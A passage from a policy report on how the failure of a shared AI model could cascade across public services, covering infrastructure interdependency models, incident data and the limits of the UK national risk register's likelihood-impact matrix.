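Regular practice is the obvious remedy. ITU points to aviation, where pilots get special training so they can still fly without satellite navigation. A hospital could sort referrals by hand for one day a month. This would take staff time, but managers would learn how many referrals their staff can handle without the model, and they might also find mistakes the model had made.

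### AI can also contain failures

AI could also stop failures from spreading, since it can monitor far more data than people can and react faster. Ross and colleagues found some experimental evidence for this in a simulated market, where they replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI models that could see an asset's true value. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value, even after sudden shocks. The models behaved alike, which helped because they were all correcting the same error.

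The researchers then gave every AI trader the same commentary, which falsely described the displayed value as 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between the price and the true value rose to five to seven times its baseline. Between 42% and 68% of the models' trades moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

A simulated market is very different from a hospital, and every trader in the experiment saw the same commentary. Still, the result suggests that shared AI can correct an error in one service and spread it in another, depending on the information it receives. For example, if several control rooms used one model to redirect ambulances, accurate data on hospital beds could help them relieve a full hospital, but they might all send more patients there if the data wrongly showed it as empty.

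AI may also help find mistakes that other models share. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims that two models had both accepted. When given one such claim and a true claim that both models had accepted, it rated the false one as more suspicious about 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets this fell to 64–66%, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector trained on hospital referrals might therefore do poorly on benefit applications, even if both services used the same models.

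Protective systems can also fail. CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers at the organisations that had installed it. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI systems protecting neighbouring parts of a network could react to each other and make a disturbance worse. A cautious government could start by letting such systems raise alarms and pause other AI tools, while leaving people to decide when to restart those tools.

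Some useful monitoring doesn't need AI. Tully's team found the hospital outages by checking every few hours whether internet services responded, and they knew of no organisation that could monitor US health systems this way in near real time. With a similar check, a government could learn within hours that a shared model had gone down in several departments. The check would not detect a model that was still responding but putting urgent referrals at the bottom of the list.

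## How infrastructure research models failures that spread

Infrastructure researchers can estimate how far a failure will spread if they know how strongly each service depends on the others. They developed their methods for systems such as electricity, water and telecommunications, but the arithmetic works equally well for AI. The hard part is finding out how much a hospital or a power grid would lose if its AI stopped working.

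### Four kinds of interdependency

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds, which researchers still use. Penn State World Campus teaches health care planners from extracts of the paper, which include these definitions and examples:

- **Physical:** one infrastructure needs the material output of another. A coal-fired power station and a railway, for instance, each supply something the other needs.
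- **Cyber:** an infrastructure needs information that reaches it through computer and communication systems. Railways use such systems to manage the movement of wagons.
- **Geographic:** parts of several infrastructures are so close together that one local event can damage them all, such as a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same bridge.
- **Logical:** the link works in some other way, often through human decisions. Cheap petrol, for example, can fill the roads with holidaymakers.

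A hospital that uses AI to sort referrals has a cyber dependency, because it needs the model's answers. It also has a physical dependency, because the supplier's data centre needs electricity. Two rival models may have a geographic dependency, because one fire could stop both if they run in neighbouring data centres. There is also a logical dependency, because a government can order its departments to stop using a model that still works, as the US government did with Anthropic's. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) observes that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links, so they could easily miss a loss of this last kind.

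The benefits office and the ambulance control room in the invented case share a supplier, but neither needs the other's AI to work. Setola and Theocharidou (2016) report in *Modelling Dependencies Between Critical Infrastructures* that some researchers do not consider geographic interdependency a dependency, because a storm that hits two systems is simply a common cause. Likewise, the power line under the bridge does not need the cable beside it. A shared AI model resembles the bridge in this way, except that the services relying on it can be hundreds of miles apart.

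Klaver and Luiijf, in *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures*, likewise count the shared use of vulnerable software as a source of common-cause failures. A dependency map therefore needs a separate entry for the supplier. A map that linked only services that need each other would not connect benefits to emergency calls, so it would not show that both could fail at the same time.

Setola and Theocharidou also describe a proposed fifth kind, social dependency, in which disruption spreads through people's behaviour. For example, trouble on the transport network can overload mobile phone networks because people make more calls or call at different times. The cascade from hospitals to ambulance control rooms in the invented case is mostly of this kind.

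Dependencies can also change during an emergency. A hospital rarely needs diesel deliveries until a storm cuts the power and its generator runs low. Then it needs fuel, a lorry, a driver and a clear road. Similarly, a hospital that uses AI to sort referrals may not need clerks who can sort them by hand until the AI stops working. An assessor who lists only what the hospital uses on a normal day would miss these dependencies.

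### Calculating how losses spread

The inoperability input-output model turns these links into numbers. Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang introduced it in 2001, adapting a method that the economist Wassily Leontief had devised to trace how industries supply one another. Its basic equation is

*q* = *Aq* + *c*.

Here *q* is a list of losses, one for each sector. Each loss ranges from 0, when the sector delivers everything it planned to, to 1, when it delivers nothing. The list *c* gives the losses that the original event causes directly. *A* is a table of coefficients, where *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of sector *j*'s loss that passes to sector *i*. The losses *q* appear on both sides of the equation because a sector can pass its loss on, sometimes back to the sector it came from.

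Solving the equation for *q* gives

*q* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*c*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the power of −1 means the matrix inverse, the equivalent of dividing by *I* − *A*.

Suppose an AI service that hospitals and the electricity grid both use loses 10% of its function. These coefficients are invented:

| Sector affected | Share of AI's loss passed on | Share of electricity's loss passed on |
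|---|---|---|
| AI | – | 0.6 |
| Electricity | 0.2 | – |
| Hospitals | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Nothing depends on hospitals in this example. The three losses are therefore:

- AI = 0.1 + 0.6 × electricity
- Electricity = 0.2 × AI
- Hospitals = 0.3 × AI + 0.5 × electricity

Substituting the second line into the first gives AI = 0.1 + 0.12 × AI, so AI's loss is 0.1/0.88, or 11.4%. Electricity then loses 2.3% and hospitals lose 4.5%. A health department that considered only its hospitals' direct use of AI would have calculated 0.3 × 10%, or 3%, and missed a third of the loss.

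The same answer comes from following the failure one step at a time, because (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ equals *I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ and so on. Each term adds the losses that arrive after one more step:

| Step | AI | Electricity | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fault | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.24% | 0.36% |
| 4 | 0.14% | 0 | 0.12% |
| All later steps | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.07% |
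| Total | 11.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

The health department missed 1.5 points. One point comes from the simple chain in which AI disrupts electricity and electricity disrupts hospitals, and about half a point comes from the loop between AI and electricity. The chain would be worth calculating even if such loops were rare.

The result is sensitive to numbers that a health department would have no reason to know. If the grid's dependence on AI were 0.4 instead of 0.2, hospitals would lose 6.6%, even though nothing about the hospitals had changed.

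The table of coefficients also shows which sector is most influential. Setola and Theocharidou describe adding up each column to find how much loss a sector passes directly to all the others. In the example, electricity scores 1.1 and AI scores 0.5. If benefits offices and control rooms adopted the same AI, each with a coefficient of 0.3, AI's total would more than double to 1.1, even if the departments already using it became no more dependent on it.

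### Where the calculation goes wrong

The inoperability model works best for small disruptions, but emergency planners worry most about complete failures. If the AI service in the example failed completely, its calculated total loss would be 1/0.88, or 114%, which is impossible. Researchers who use economic data often limit the original loss to 10%, because a large disruption can change how sectors depend on one another, according to Sellevåg (2021) in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

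One remedy is to let the coefficients change as the failure gets worse. Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio (2025), in *Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modeling of a System of Systems*, give the example of a telecommunications network that can run on backup units during a minor power problem but may stop altogether in a blackout. They use a small coefficient for minor power losses and a large one for severe losses, and test the method on linked power and water networks with five possible states each. This would suit AI well, because a hospital might easily cope with losing a tenth of its AI capacity by having clerks sort the overflow, but the same clerks could not sort everything if it lost all of that capacity.

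Researchers have also added time. In the dynamic version of the model, each sector has a recovery rate, and its loss moves towards the level in the basic equation at that rate:

*q*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*t*) + *K*[*Aq*(*t*) + *c*(*t*) − *q*(*t*)].

*K* contains the recovery rates, and *t* is the number of time steps. In Sellevåg's example, a sector that takes 30 days to recover from complete failure to a 5% loss has a recovery rate of about 0.1 per day.

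Sellevåg applied this version to a fictitious case with 13 sectors. When one sector had a twelve-hour outage, losses in the sectors it affected indirectly peaked about 40 to 80 hours after the outage began. If AI failures behaved similarly, a supplier could announce a fix before losses in other departments peaked. The timing depends on the assumption that sectors recover quickly at first and then more slowly, which Sellevåg accepts will not fit every case. A hospital with thousands of unread referrals, for example, might recover slowly at first and then faster.

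His case also shows how the choice of sectors can hide a cascade. Apart from health itself, only defence depends on health in his matrix, and benefits and emergency calls are not among the 13 sectors. If hospitals failed, the model would show almost no effect on other sectors. Nobody entered numbers for a cascade from hospitals to control rooms, so a government using this matrix would wrongly conclude that one could not happen.

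Inoperability usually measures how much of a service goes undelivered, so it can miss silent errors. An AI model that returns an answer for every referral has an inoperability of 0, even if it puts the most urgent patients last. Setola and Theocharidou report that researchers can avoid this problem for drinking water by describing its pressure and its biological and chemical purity. An assessor could similarly measure both the number of referrals the AI processes and the share it ranks correctly.

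### How two networks can collapse together

The inoperability model treats electricity as a single unit that can lose, say, 2% or 20% of its function. Network models instead represent individual power stations, servers or hospitals as points, called nodes, and the connections between them as lines. Researchers can then study whether failures in a few places can bring down the whole system.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010, studied two networks that need each other. Power stations supply electricity to computers in a communication network, and those computers control the power stations. Each node depends on exactly one node in the other network. A failure then spreads as follows:

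1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them stop.
2. The power network breaks into pieces. Stations outside the largest connected piece stop working, along with their computers.
3. The communication network, now missing those computers, breaks up too. Computers outside its largest piece stop, along with the power stations they control.
4. The process goes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

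The researchers solved this mathematically for very large networks with random connections. If nodes in both networks have *k* connections on average, the system survives only if more than 2.4554/*k* of the nodes remain after the first failures. The threshold for a single network is 1/*k*. With an average of four connections per node, two dependent networks need about 61% of their nodes to survive the first failures, while a single network needs 25%.

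The way they fail is different as well. These figures come from solving the researchers' equations for an average of four connections:

| Nodes that fail at first | Still working in a single network | Still working in two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0 |
| 70% | 9% | 0 |

A single network gets steadily worse as nodes fail, but the dependent pair drops from 37% to zero when another 1% of nodes fail. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast. If real infrastructure behaved like this, officials could learn very little about a severe failure from a mild one. A grid that had survived several mild failures might be close to collapse without anyone knowing.

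Buldyrev and colleagues also found that well-connected hubs offer less protection when two networks depend on each other than they do in a single network. Hubs normally hold a network together when nodes fail at random, but a hub in one of two dependent networks may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it. For example, a large regional hospital could be central to the movement of patients and still depend on a small software supplier.

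The assumptions leave out much of what keeps services running. A node either works or does not, so the model excludes backup batteries, half-staffed wards and paper forms. Nobody repairs anything while the failure spreads. Each node stops as soon as it loses its connection to the largest connected part of its own network. This makes some sense for a power station but very little for a benefits office, since an office in Leeds can pay claims without contacting one in Cardiff. The threshold is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large network, so it would be less sharp in a country with a few hundred hospitals.

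*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper with the same title, also covers networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network. Hospitals are closer to this case, since some would still have staff sorting referrals by hand.

The two-network model fits a shared AI provider poorly because its nodes depend on one another in pairs. When one supplier serves every hospital, they can all lose the service at once without failures passing back and forth between networks. The model seems more useful for electricity grids and data centres, which increasingly depend on each other. Even there, an engineer would want to know which grid controls stop working without AI, since most of the danger in the model comes from nodes with no alternative.

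### What recorded incidents show

The best evidence on how often failures spread comes from a Dutch-led team that collected news reports of serious infrastructure disruptions. *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) analysed the European incidents in a worldwide database of more than 2,375. The same researchers' follow-up, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (2010), included data to June 2009 and drew on a database that had grown to more than 4,500 incidents.

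The researchers found that fewer sectors start cascades than in many models. The main ones are energy and telecommunications, according to Setola and Theocharidou's summary of this work. Incidents caused by a failure elsewhere were more common than most people believed. They were about twice as common as the incidents that started cascades, so an incident that spread caused about two others on average.

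Operators stop most cascades quickly, and a failure rarely reaches infrastructure four or five steps away. The worked example fits this pattern fairly well, since nearly all of the hospitals' loss occurred within three steps, but it cannot confirm the pattern because its coefficients are invented.

Mutual dependence rarely appears in the record of past failures. Setola and Theocharidou report that researchers found no case in which one infrastructure disrupted another and then could not recover because it needed the one it had disrupted. The two-network model relies on this kind of deadlock. They also describe a milder loop in California in 2001, when power cuts reduced natural gas production, which left less gas for power stations and worsened the electricity shortage. Such loops seem more likely to deepen a crisis than to make recovery impossible.

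These findings make some AI failures more plausible than others. A shared AI provider resembles energy and telecommunications because many services depend on it, while it depends little on most of them. We should therefore worry more about a failure that spreads from the provider than about one that starts in a hospital and spreads through several departments.

However, the database depends on what journalists noticed, and they are much more likely to report that a blackout stopped the trains than that slow referrals led to more ambulance calls. The data also end in 2009, before public services used anything like today's AI. The low number of loops before then is therefore weak evidence about a grid that uses AI to manage its supply and also powers the data centres where the AI runs.

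Official records are patchy too, though they might fill some of the gaps. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tried to list major cross-border incidents from official and reliable sources in *Cross-border impacts on Networks due to natural hazards* (2023), and found this harder than it had expected.

### Whether governments have the data

The different models need very different information:

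| Method | What it needs | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inoperability model with economic data | Sales between industries, from national statistics | What a service pays for AI says little about how much it needs it |
| Inoperability model with expert estimates | Operators' estimates of how much they would lose | Few operators have experienced a long AI outage |
| Network model | The nodes in each network and the links between them | Services may not know which AI models their software suppliers use |
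| Detailed simulation | The behaviour of individual components | Operators are reluctant to share such data |

Economic data are the easiest to get because statistics offices already publish them. But *Critical infrastructure dependency assessment using the input–output inoperability model* (Setola, De Porcellinis and Sforna, 2009) warns that such data capture only one dimension of dependence and can make the results less reliable. A hospital might spend a tiny part of its budget on an AI subscription yet be unable to sort its referrals without it.

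The economic version of the model can also miss losses among an AI company's customers. Sellevåg explains that it treats an outage as a fall in demand, which passes from customers back to their suppliers. If an AI company stopped working, it would buy less electricity, so the model would show a loss in the electricity sector. Hospitals sell almost nothing to AI companies, so the model would show hardly any loss for them, even though the outage would keep their patients waiting.

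Asking operators avoids both problems. Setola and colleagues proposed interviewing experts in each sector about how an outage elsewhere would affect their own service. Sellevåg expects their answers to be fairly reliable because operators know their own systems, but they often struggle to say how their own failure would affect others. In the invented case, officials should therefore ask both the control room and the hospitals what happens when hospitals fall behind.

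The experts choose values from 0 (no effect) to 0.5 (a complete stop). The coefficients in the worked example are very large by this standard. In Sellevåg's matrix for an outage of six to twelve hours, health depends most on water and air transport, each with a coefficient of 0.05.

A hospital could also measure its dependence directly by having staff regularly practice sorting referrals by hand. If they sorted only 400 of the usual 1,000 in a day, the coefficient for that task would be 0.6, a better estimate than one from an interview.

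Sellevåg recommends that Norway build a national database of such coefficients, with separate tables for seven lengths of outage, from less than two hours to more than a week. With 13 sectors, each table has 169 entries, so the database would need 1,183 estimates. Collecting them would take a lot of interviews, but many entries would be close to zero, and a government interested in AI could start with the one column that shows which sectors depend on it.

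Governments do hold some of this information. *Infrastructure interdependency analysis* (Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles, 2009) examined for public bodies in the United Kingdom whether tools for analysing interdependencies were feasible. The UK government now has a map of infrastructure dependencies. There are good reasons to keep a detailed map secret, since it would also be useful to an attacker, but outsiders then cannot easily check whether it includes AI suppliers or only power lines, pipes and cables.

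Digital suppliers are particularly easy to leave out of a dependency map. Klaver and Luiijf find that most countries struggle to identify which information systems are critical, because many are hidden inside other services or belong to companies that no ministry supervises. Most EU states do not classify their main population and address registers as critical, although a benefits office could do little without them. A new digital service can also become essential within a few years, so even an accurate map soon needs updating.

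### How well the models predict real outages

There is little evidence that any of these models can predict how far a new kind of failure will spread. Researchers have applied the inoperability model to blackouts, hurricanes, cyber attacks and pandemics, but a model can describe a past disaster well and still forecast the next one badly. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) warns that methods based on past failures may predict new disasters poorly, and that researchers have no standard way of collecting records of those failures.

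Buldyrev and colleagues report excellent agreement between their theory and computer simulations. This agreement shows that they solved their equations correctly, but not that real power and communication networks behave like the simulated ones.

A more detailed model is not necessarily more useful. Some simulations represent each organisation or component as a separate agent with its own behaviour. *Agent Based Input-Output Interdependency Model* (Oliva, Panzieri and Setola, 2010) notes that these are often difficult to validate because sufficiently detailed data may not exist. Setola and Theocharidou add that a complex simulation can hide many subjective assumptions. A minister would probably find it easier to challenge nine coefficients on one page than thousands of settings in a computer program.

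Before the next large software outage, a government could write down how much it expects each sector to lose if a particular supplier fails, then compare those estimates with the actual losses. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage would have been a good test because researchers recorded which hospital systems stopped and for how long.

### Adding AI to the models

Recent research has done better at explaining why these models should include AI than at supplying numbers for them. Thapa and colleagues argue that shared AI models, common data and automated systems that act in step can all spread a failure along paths that physical models do not show. They also treat the whole AI supply chain, including training data, cloud providers and update channels, as a possible common cause of failure. They suggest that operators keep a record of these components. A government could use such records to identify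 which suppliers to put on its map, but the review is qualitative and does not estimate how much loss would pass along each link.

Another approach is to start from the AI system and work out what harm it could lead to. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, breaking an accident into a sequence of events and estimating the chance of each. For a power network, an engineer can list the generators, transformers and circuit breakers, find out how often each fails, and combine the rates.

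*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessing risk from the failure rates of a system's parts doesn't work for modern AI, because nobody can divide a model into parts with known failure rates. A model's behaviour can also change when a developer retrains it, and an advanced system may find ways to fail that its designers never considered. The argument is strong when applied to AI agents and hidden errors, but it applies much less to ordinary outages, since a supplier can count how often its service has gone down.

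In this method, assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace the paths by which each could harm society. They also work backwards from possible harms to find paths they have missed. They then place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

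The bands reflect uncertainty better than a precise figure, but they widen quickly when a failure has several steps. Suppose a faulty update makes an AI model misrank referrals, hospital staff fail to notice for a week, and the extra calls overwhelm ambulance control rooms. If the chance of each step is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the chance of the whole sequence in a year is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000.

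That range would be of little use to an official as a forecast, but it could still help with choosing a safeguard. Making any one step ten times less likely makes the whole sequence ten times less likely, wherever in the range the true figure lies. If daily spot checks by a doctor would make the second step ten times less likely, the hospital can start the checks without first settling the other two estimates.

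## Whether a likelihood-impact matrix can show a cascade

A likelihood-impact matrix can show a cascade if officials score the whole sequence of failures as one scenario. If they score each failure separately, the matrix looks the same whether or not the failures are connected.

Officials could record a cascade in the worst-case scenario for the risk that starts it, as a separate entry, or as links between existing entries. They could also leave it out of the register and prepare for consequences that many emergencies share.

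### Two services that share a provider

Suppose two public services each have a 4% chance of a serious failure over five years, and each failure would cost £800 million and cause no other harm. On the UK scales, both services score 3 for likelihood and 3 for economic cost.

If two services each have a 4% chance of failing within five years, and they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing both in that period is 4% × 4%, or 0.16%. If both depend on one AI provider and fail if and only if it does, the chance is 4%.

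| Over five years | Unrelated causes | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neither service fails | 92.16% | 96% |
| Only one fails, costing £800 million | 7.68% | 0 |
| Both fail, costing £1.6 billion | 0.16% | 4% |
| Likelihood score for losing both | 1 | 3 |
| Economic score for losing both | 4 | 4 |
| Average cost | £64 million | £64 million |

Losing both services is 25 times as likely with a shared provider, and the combined cost raises the economic score from 3 to 4. A joint entry would show this, but the two separate entries stay in the same place on the matrix. Both owners have estimated their own risk correctly, so rechecking their figures would not reveal the joint risk.

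The average cost is £64 million under both arrangements, so the Swiss method of multiplying damage by frequency would also rank them equally. A shared provider lowers the chance of any failure from 7.84% to 4%, but when it fails, both services need help at once. If each had planned to borrow staff from the other, losing both could cost well over £1.6 billion.

Most real services would fall between these extremes. If the provider had a 1% chance of failing, and all other failures had unrelated causes, the chance of losing both services would be about 1.1%, which still scores 3. Officials could therefore justify a joint entry even if the provider caused only a quarter of each service's failures.

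The higher economic score depends more on where the bands fall. If each failure cost £400 million, losing both would cost £800 million and still score 3. With a fully shared provider, the joint entry would then occupy the same square as the two separate entries.

### A cascade inside one entry

The national power outage entry in the UK register is the best example of a single risk whose worst case includes a cascade. In the government's scenario, everyone without a backup generator loses power instantly. Water and sewage, fuel distribution and communications then fail rapidly. The entry has the highest possible impact score, which reflects harm in several sectors.

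Officials revised the entry in 2026 using lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. *NESO's North Hyde report*, the UK government's response to the energy system operator's investigation of a substation fire, attributes that blackout to a series of cascading events and voltage problems, with no single cause. The government judged that the British system was highly resilient to the factors involved and that a total failure was still unlikely.

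The entry therefore has to account for faults that spread within the grid, which affect the likelihood of a national outage, and failures that spread from the grid to other services, which affect its impact. One dot can represent both because officials can trace the sequence. They know that almost every service uses electricity, and they can learn from blackouts abroad. To do the same for an AI model, they would first have to find out which services use it.

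A single entry can also represent a common-cause failure. Severe space weather has been on the register since 2011. According to the National Audit Office, it could disrupt air travel for weeks, cause local power cuts and interfere with satellites. The same solar storm can disrupt both flights and power without one failure causing the other. A faulty update to a shared AI model could similarly disrupt several services, so the matrix's format allows officials to include it.

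The impact scale stops at 5, and the national power outage already had that score, so the lessons from Spain and Portugal could not raise it. If hospitals came to rely on AI models in distant data centres, a blackout would do more harm, but its dot on the matrix would not move. Officials would have to explain the change in the text.

A top score also affects how the government manages a risk. In a June 2025 update on its response to the Covid inquiry, the UK government reported that the Cabinet Office and lead departments had updated the governance of each catastrophic risk. Two connected failures that each score 4 could go without this attention even if they would be catastrophic together.

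### A joint scenario of its own

Digital resilience failure is the entry closest to a joint scenario for a shared AI provider. It also partly meets an ITU recommendation that governments recognise accidental digital disruption as a core risk.

The entry's uncertainty range, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, is too wide to show whether services share a provider. It covers three likelihood bands and three impact bands, or nine of the matrix's 25 squares. In the two-service example, the range includes both the square for losing one service and the square for losing both through a shared provider, so a minister could not tell from the matrix which to prepare for.

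Writing a joint scenario for every combination of risks would be impractical. The 95 risks in the UK register make 4,465 pairs and 138,415 groups of three. Most of these would be too unlikely or unimportant to justify the work.

Starting with providers would make the task much smaller. If government services relied on ten AI providers, officials could write ten scenarios and list the affected services in each. But providers have suppliers too. A commentary for the defence and security think tank RUSI gives the example of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. A fault there can take down a significant part of the internet, and a flaw in React, a widely used software component, can destabilise Cloudflare. Officials who stopped at the company named in each contract could miss a component that all ten providers used.

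### Links between entries

To distinguish connected failures from unrelated ones, officials need to know the chance that one service fails if another has failed, which the matrix doesn't show. In the two-service example, that chance is 4% if the causes are unrelated and 100% if the provider causes every failure. Multiplying it by the first service's 4% chance of failure gives the chance that both fail.

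The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on its review of the UK assessment, describes a method that uses such numbers, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram of connected events with a probability attached to each connection. The probabilities can come from data, models or expert judgement, but they are difficult to find. Officials could need up to 8,930 probabilities for 95 risks, because each pair of risks needs one for each direction, although many connections would be too weak to matter.

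Expert estimates could fill some of the gaps. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) suggests that developers of highly capable AI use cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how likely events are and how they affect one another. A government could ask hospital managers and benefits officials the same questions about an AI model they both use.

The Academy also describes a study for the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises the UK government. Researchers modelled how single failures in electricity and digital communications, whatever their cause, could spread to water, rail and roads. Data on the connections were scarce, so the researchers usually assumed that nearby assets were linked. This is reasonable for a substation and a pumping station, but it could miss a hospital's dependence on an AI provider in another country.

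Officials would need to record whether each link is a cascade, in which one failure causes another, or a common cause, in which both failures have the same source, because even an accurate probability does not show which it is.

### Planning for shared consequences

Officials can also prepare for the loss of a service without predicting what will cause it. Simon Harwood of Cranfield University gave an example in the House of Lords evidence transcript *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021). A hostile country or a solar storm could knock out navigation satellites, which would disrupt card payments, cash machines and the stock exchange. A plan for losing the satellites would be useful in both cases.

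The UK government relies on this argument when MPs ask about simultaneous emergencies. In March 2026, an MP asked whether the country could withstand extreme weather, a cyber attack and supply chain disruption at the same time. Jarvis replied that the government was developing "flexible, generic capabilities" for the common consequences of several events at once.

This is a good reply for many AI outages. Staff who can sort hospital referrals by hand would help whether a faulty update, an attacker or a government ban stopped the model. Officials would not need to have predicted the cause, or even listed AI in the register.

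Even if the capability is generic, they would still need to know how many staff to have ready, which depends on the connections between services. Suppose the government keeps enough reserve staff to replace the AI in one of the two services. If the causes are unrelated, the reserve is large enough in 98% of the five-year periods with any failure, because only one service fails. If a shared provider causes every failure, both services fail together and the reserve is never large enough.

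The reply is much weaker for systematic errors, because stockpiles and computer-recovery teams would do little to find and reopen wrongly decided cases.

### How matrices misrank risks

Some problems with matrices arise even without cascades. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from an influential 2008 critique by the risk analyst Anthony Cox. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, while another spills 10 pounds once a week. A US military matrix would arguably treat both as frequent but rate the larger spill as more serious, so it would rank the weekly spill first, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

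The UK bands can produce a similar mistake. An event with a 4.9% chance of costing £950 million has an average cost of £46.6 million, and scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for cost. An event with a 5.1% chance of costing £110 million has an average cost of only £5.6 million, but it looks worse because it scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for cost.

Krisper, citing Cox, reports that matrices can do worse than random ranking when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated. AI outages could easily follow this pattern, with frequent brief interruptions and rare long failures across several services.

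Likelihood scores also depend on how finely officials divide the risks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that at least one major AI provider will fail within five years. As a single entry, this risk scores 4. If officials instead give separate entries to five equally reliable providers with unrelated faults, each provider has a 4.4% chance of failing and scores 3. With 30 such providers and the same 20% overall chance, each has a 0.7% chance and scores 2.

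Broad entries cause different problems. David Blagden of the University of Exeter told the House of Lords that "terrorism" could mean anything from a single murder to a nuclear attack. He also questioned ranking international conflict above a chemical, biological or nuclear attack, since such an attack could be the worst result of a conflict. The same problem could arise if officials ranked an AI model's failure separately from the hospital crisis it caused.

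Krisper would replace matrices with numerical estimates and a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given amount. In the two-service example, if the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing at least £800 million is 7.84% and the chance of losing at least £1.6 billion is 0.16%. If the services share a provider, both chances are 4%. The curve would show this difference, which the average cost does not, but only if the analyst knew that the services shared a provider.

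Koessler and Schuett, who study AI risk, strongly recommend matrices for comparing and prioritising risks, though they advise companies to use several techniques together. This seems a sensible use of a matrix, as long as another part of the assessment deals with the connections between risks.

### Criticism of the British assessment

In January 2021, the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 classified assessment, which covered more than 130 risks. The Academy concluded that accounting for cascades and simultaneous emergencies would require a "significant change in mindset" from the focus on individual risks.

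The Royal Academy of Engineering also warned that one worst case can hide cumulative risk, because the same risk can take many forms with very different scores. A specific AI failure, such as a faulty update that stops three named services on a Monday in January, is extremely unlikely. The chance that some AI fault will disrupt some combination of services is much higher, and matters more to a government deciding how many reserve staff to train.

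The Academy made 13 recommendations, including using a range of scenarios for each risk and conducting a cross-government study of how risks are connected. It also wanted decisions to depend more on impact and preparedness than on likelihood, which officials often struggle to estimate. For AI, officials would assess how long hospitals and benefits offices could manage without the model, even if nobody could agree on the chance of losing it.

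Another recommendation was to assess chronic risks in a separate but linked process. The government now does this, so AI has no dot on the matrix.

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report based on evidence from 85 witnesses, concluded that the UK's risk assessment process failed to account for interconnected or cascading risks and was biased against unlikely but severe ones. The committee warned that scoring likelihood and impact could mislead the government and give it false confidence. It cited an earlier official projection of 100 deaths from a new infectious disease, a figure COVID-19 had far surpassed.

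In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK government agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's report. The government has since added the digital resilience entry and revised the power outage entry, so the committee's description is partly out of date. Each change puts the spread of a failure inside a single scenario and adds no connections between the dots on the matrix.

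In RUSI's *Half of the National Risk Register is Missing*, Suzanne Raine, a trustee of the think tank, described the matrix as a picture of risks rather than a system for managing them. Departments monitored their own risks, with different thresholds for alarm, and no central body weighed all the warnings against one another. She wanted a central team in the Cabinet Office to monitor changes and formally raise the alarm.

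Her proposal would suit the failure of a shared AI model well. A hospital might notice slightly longer waits, a benefits office a few more appeals, and a control room some oddly ranked calls. Each sign might not trigger an alarm on its own, but a central team that received all three reports could suspect a common cause. A more accurate matrix would not provide that warning, because officials update it periodically and the model could fail between editions.

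### How far the government's replies cover AI

One defence of the matrix is that it is only a communication tool. Arrows between 95 dots would make quick comparisons much harder. No one-page picture can explain every cascade, and the details can go in the scenarios and plans behind the matrix.

This defence works for a power outage, where those details exist, but less well for AI, because the public documents contain no scenario in which one model fails across several services. People also use the matrix for more than communication. The Academy found that officials used the assessment to prioritise planning, and the UK government tells businesses that its standard scales help them prioritise their actions. A missing AI entry could therefore affect which emergencies people prepare for.

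The government can also reply that it asks officials to look for connections, though it does not appear to require them to. Jarvis told Parliament that policy makers are "encouraged" to identify linked and compounding risks, whereas risk owners "must" account for the effects of chronic ones.

The assessment would probably depend on the weaker request to cover the failure of a model that hospitals and benefits offices share, and someone would first have to recognise that failure as an acute risk. The government has not published the links that officials found, so outsiders cannot check whether any involve AI.

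There is good evidence that in 2021 the weakness extended beyond the public register, because the House of Lords committee checked its conclusions against a restricted version marked Official-Sensitive. The current classified assessment may still contain what the public version lacks. The 2021 check is only weak evidence against this, because the method has since changed and the committee may not have seen the most sensitive material.

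A parliamentary committee could settle part of the question by asking ministers whether any scenario in the classified assessment involves one AI provider failing in more than one sector, and whether that scenario has an owner. The government could answer yes or no to both without exposing any vulnerability, because it would not have to name the provider or the services.

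## What COVID-19 reviews found about planning in separate departments

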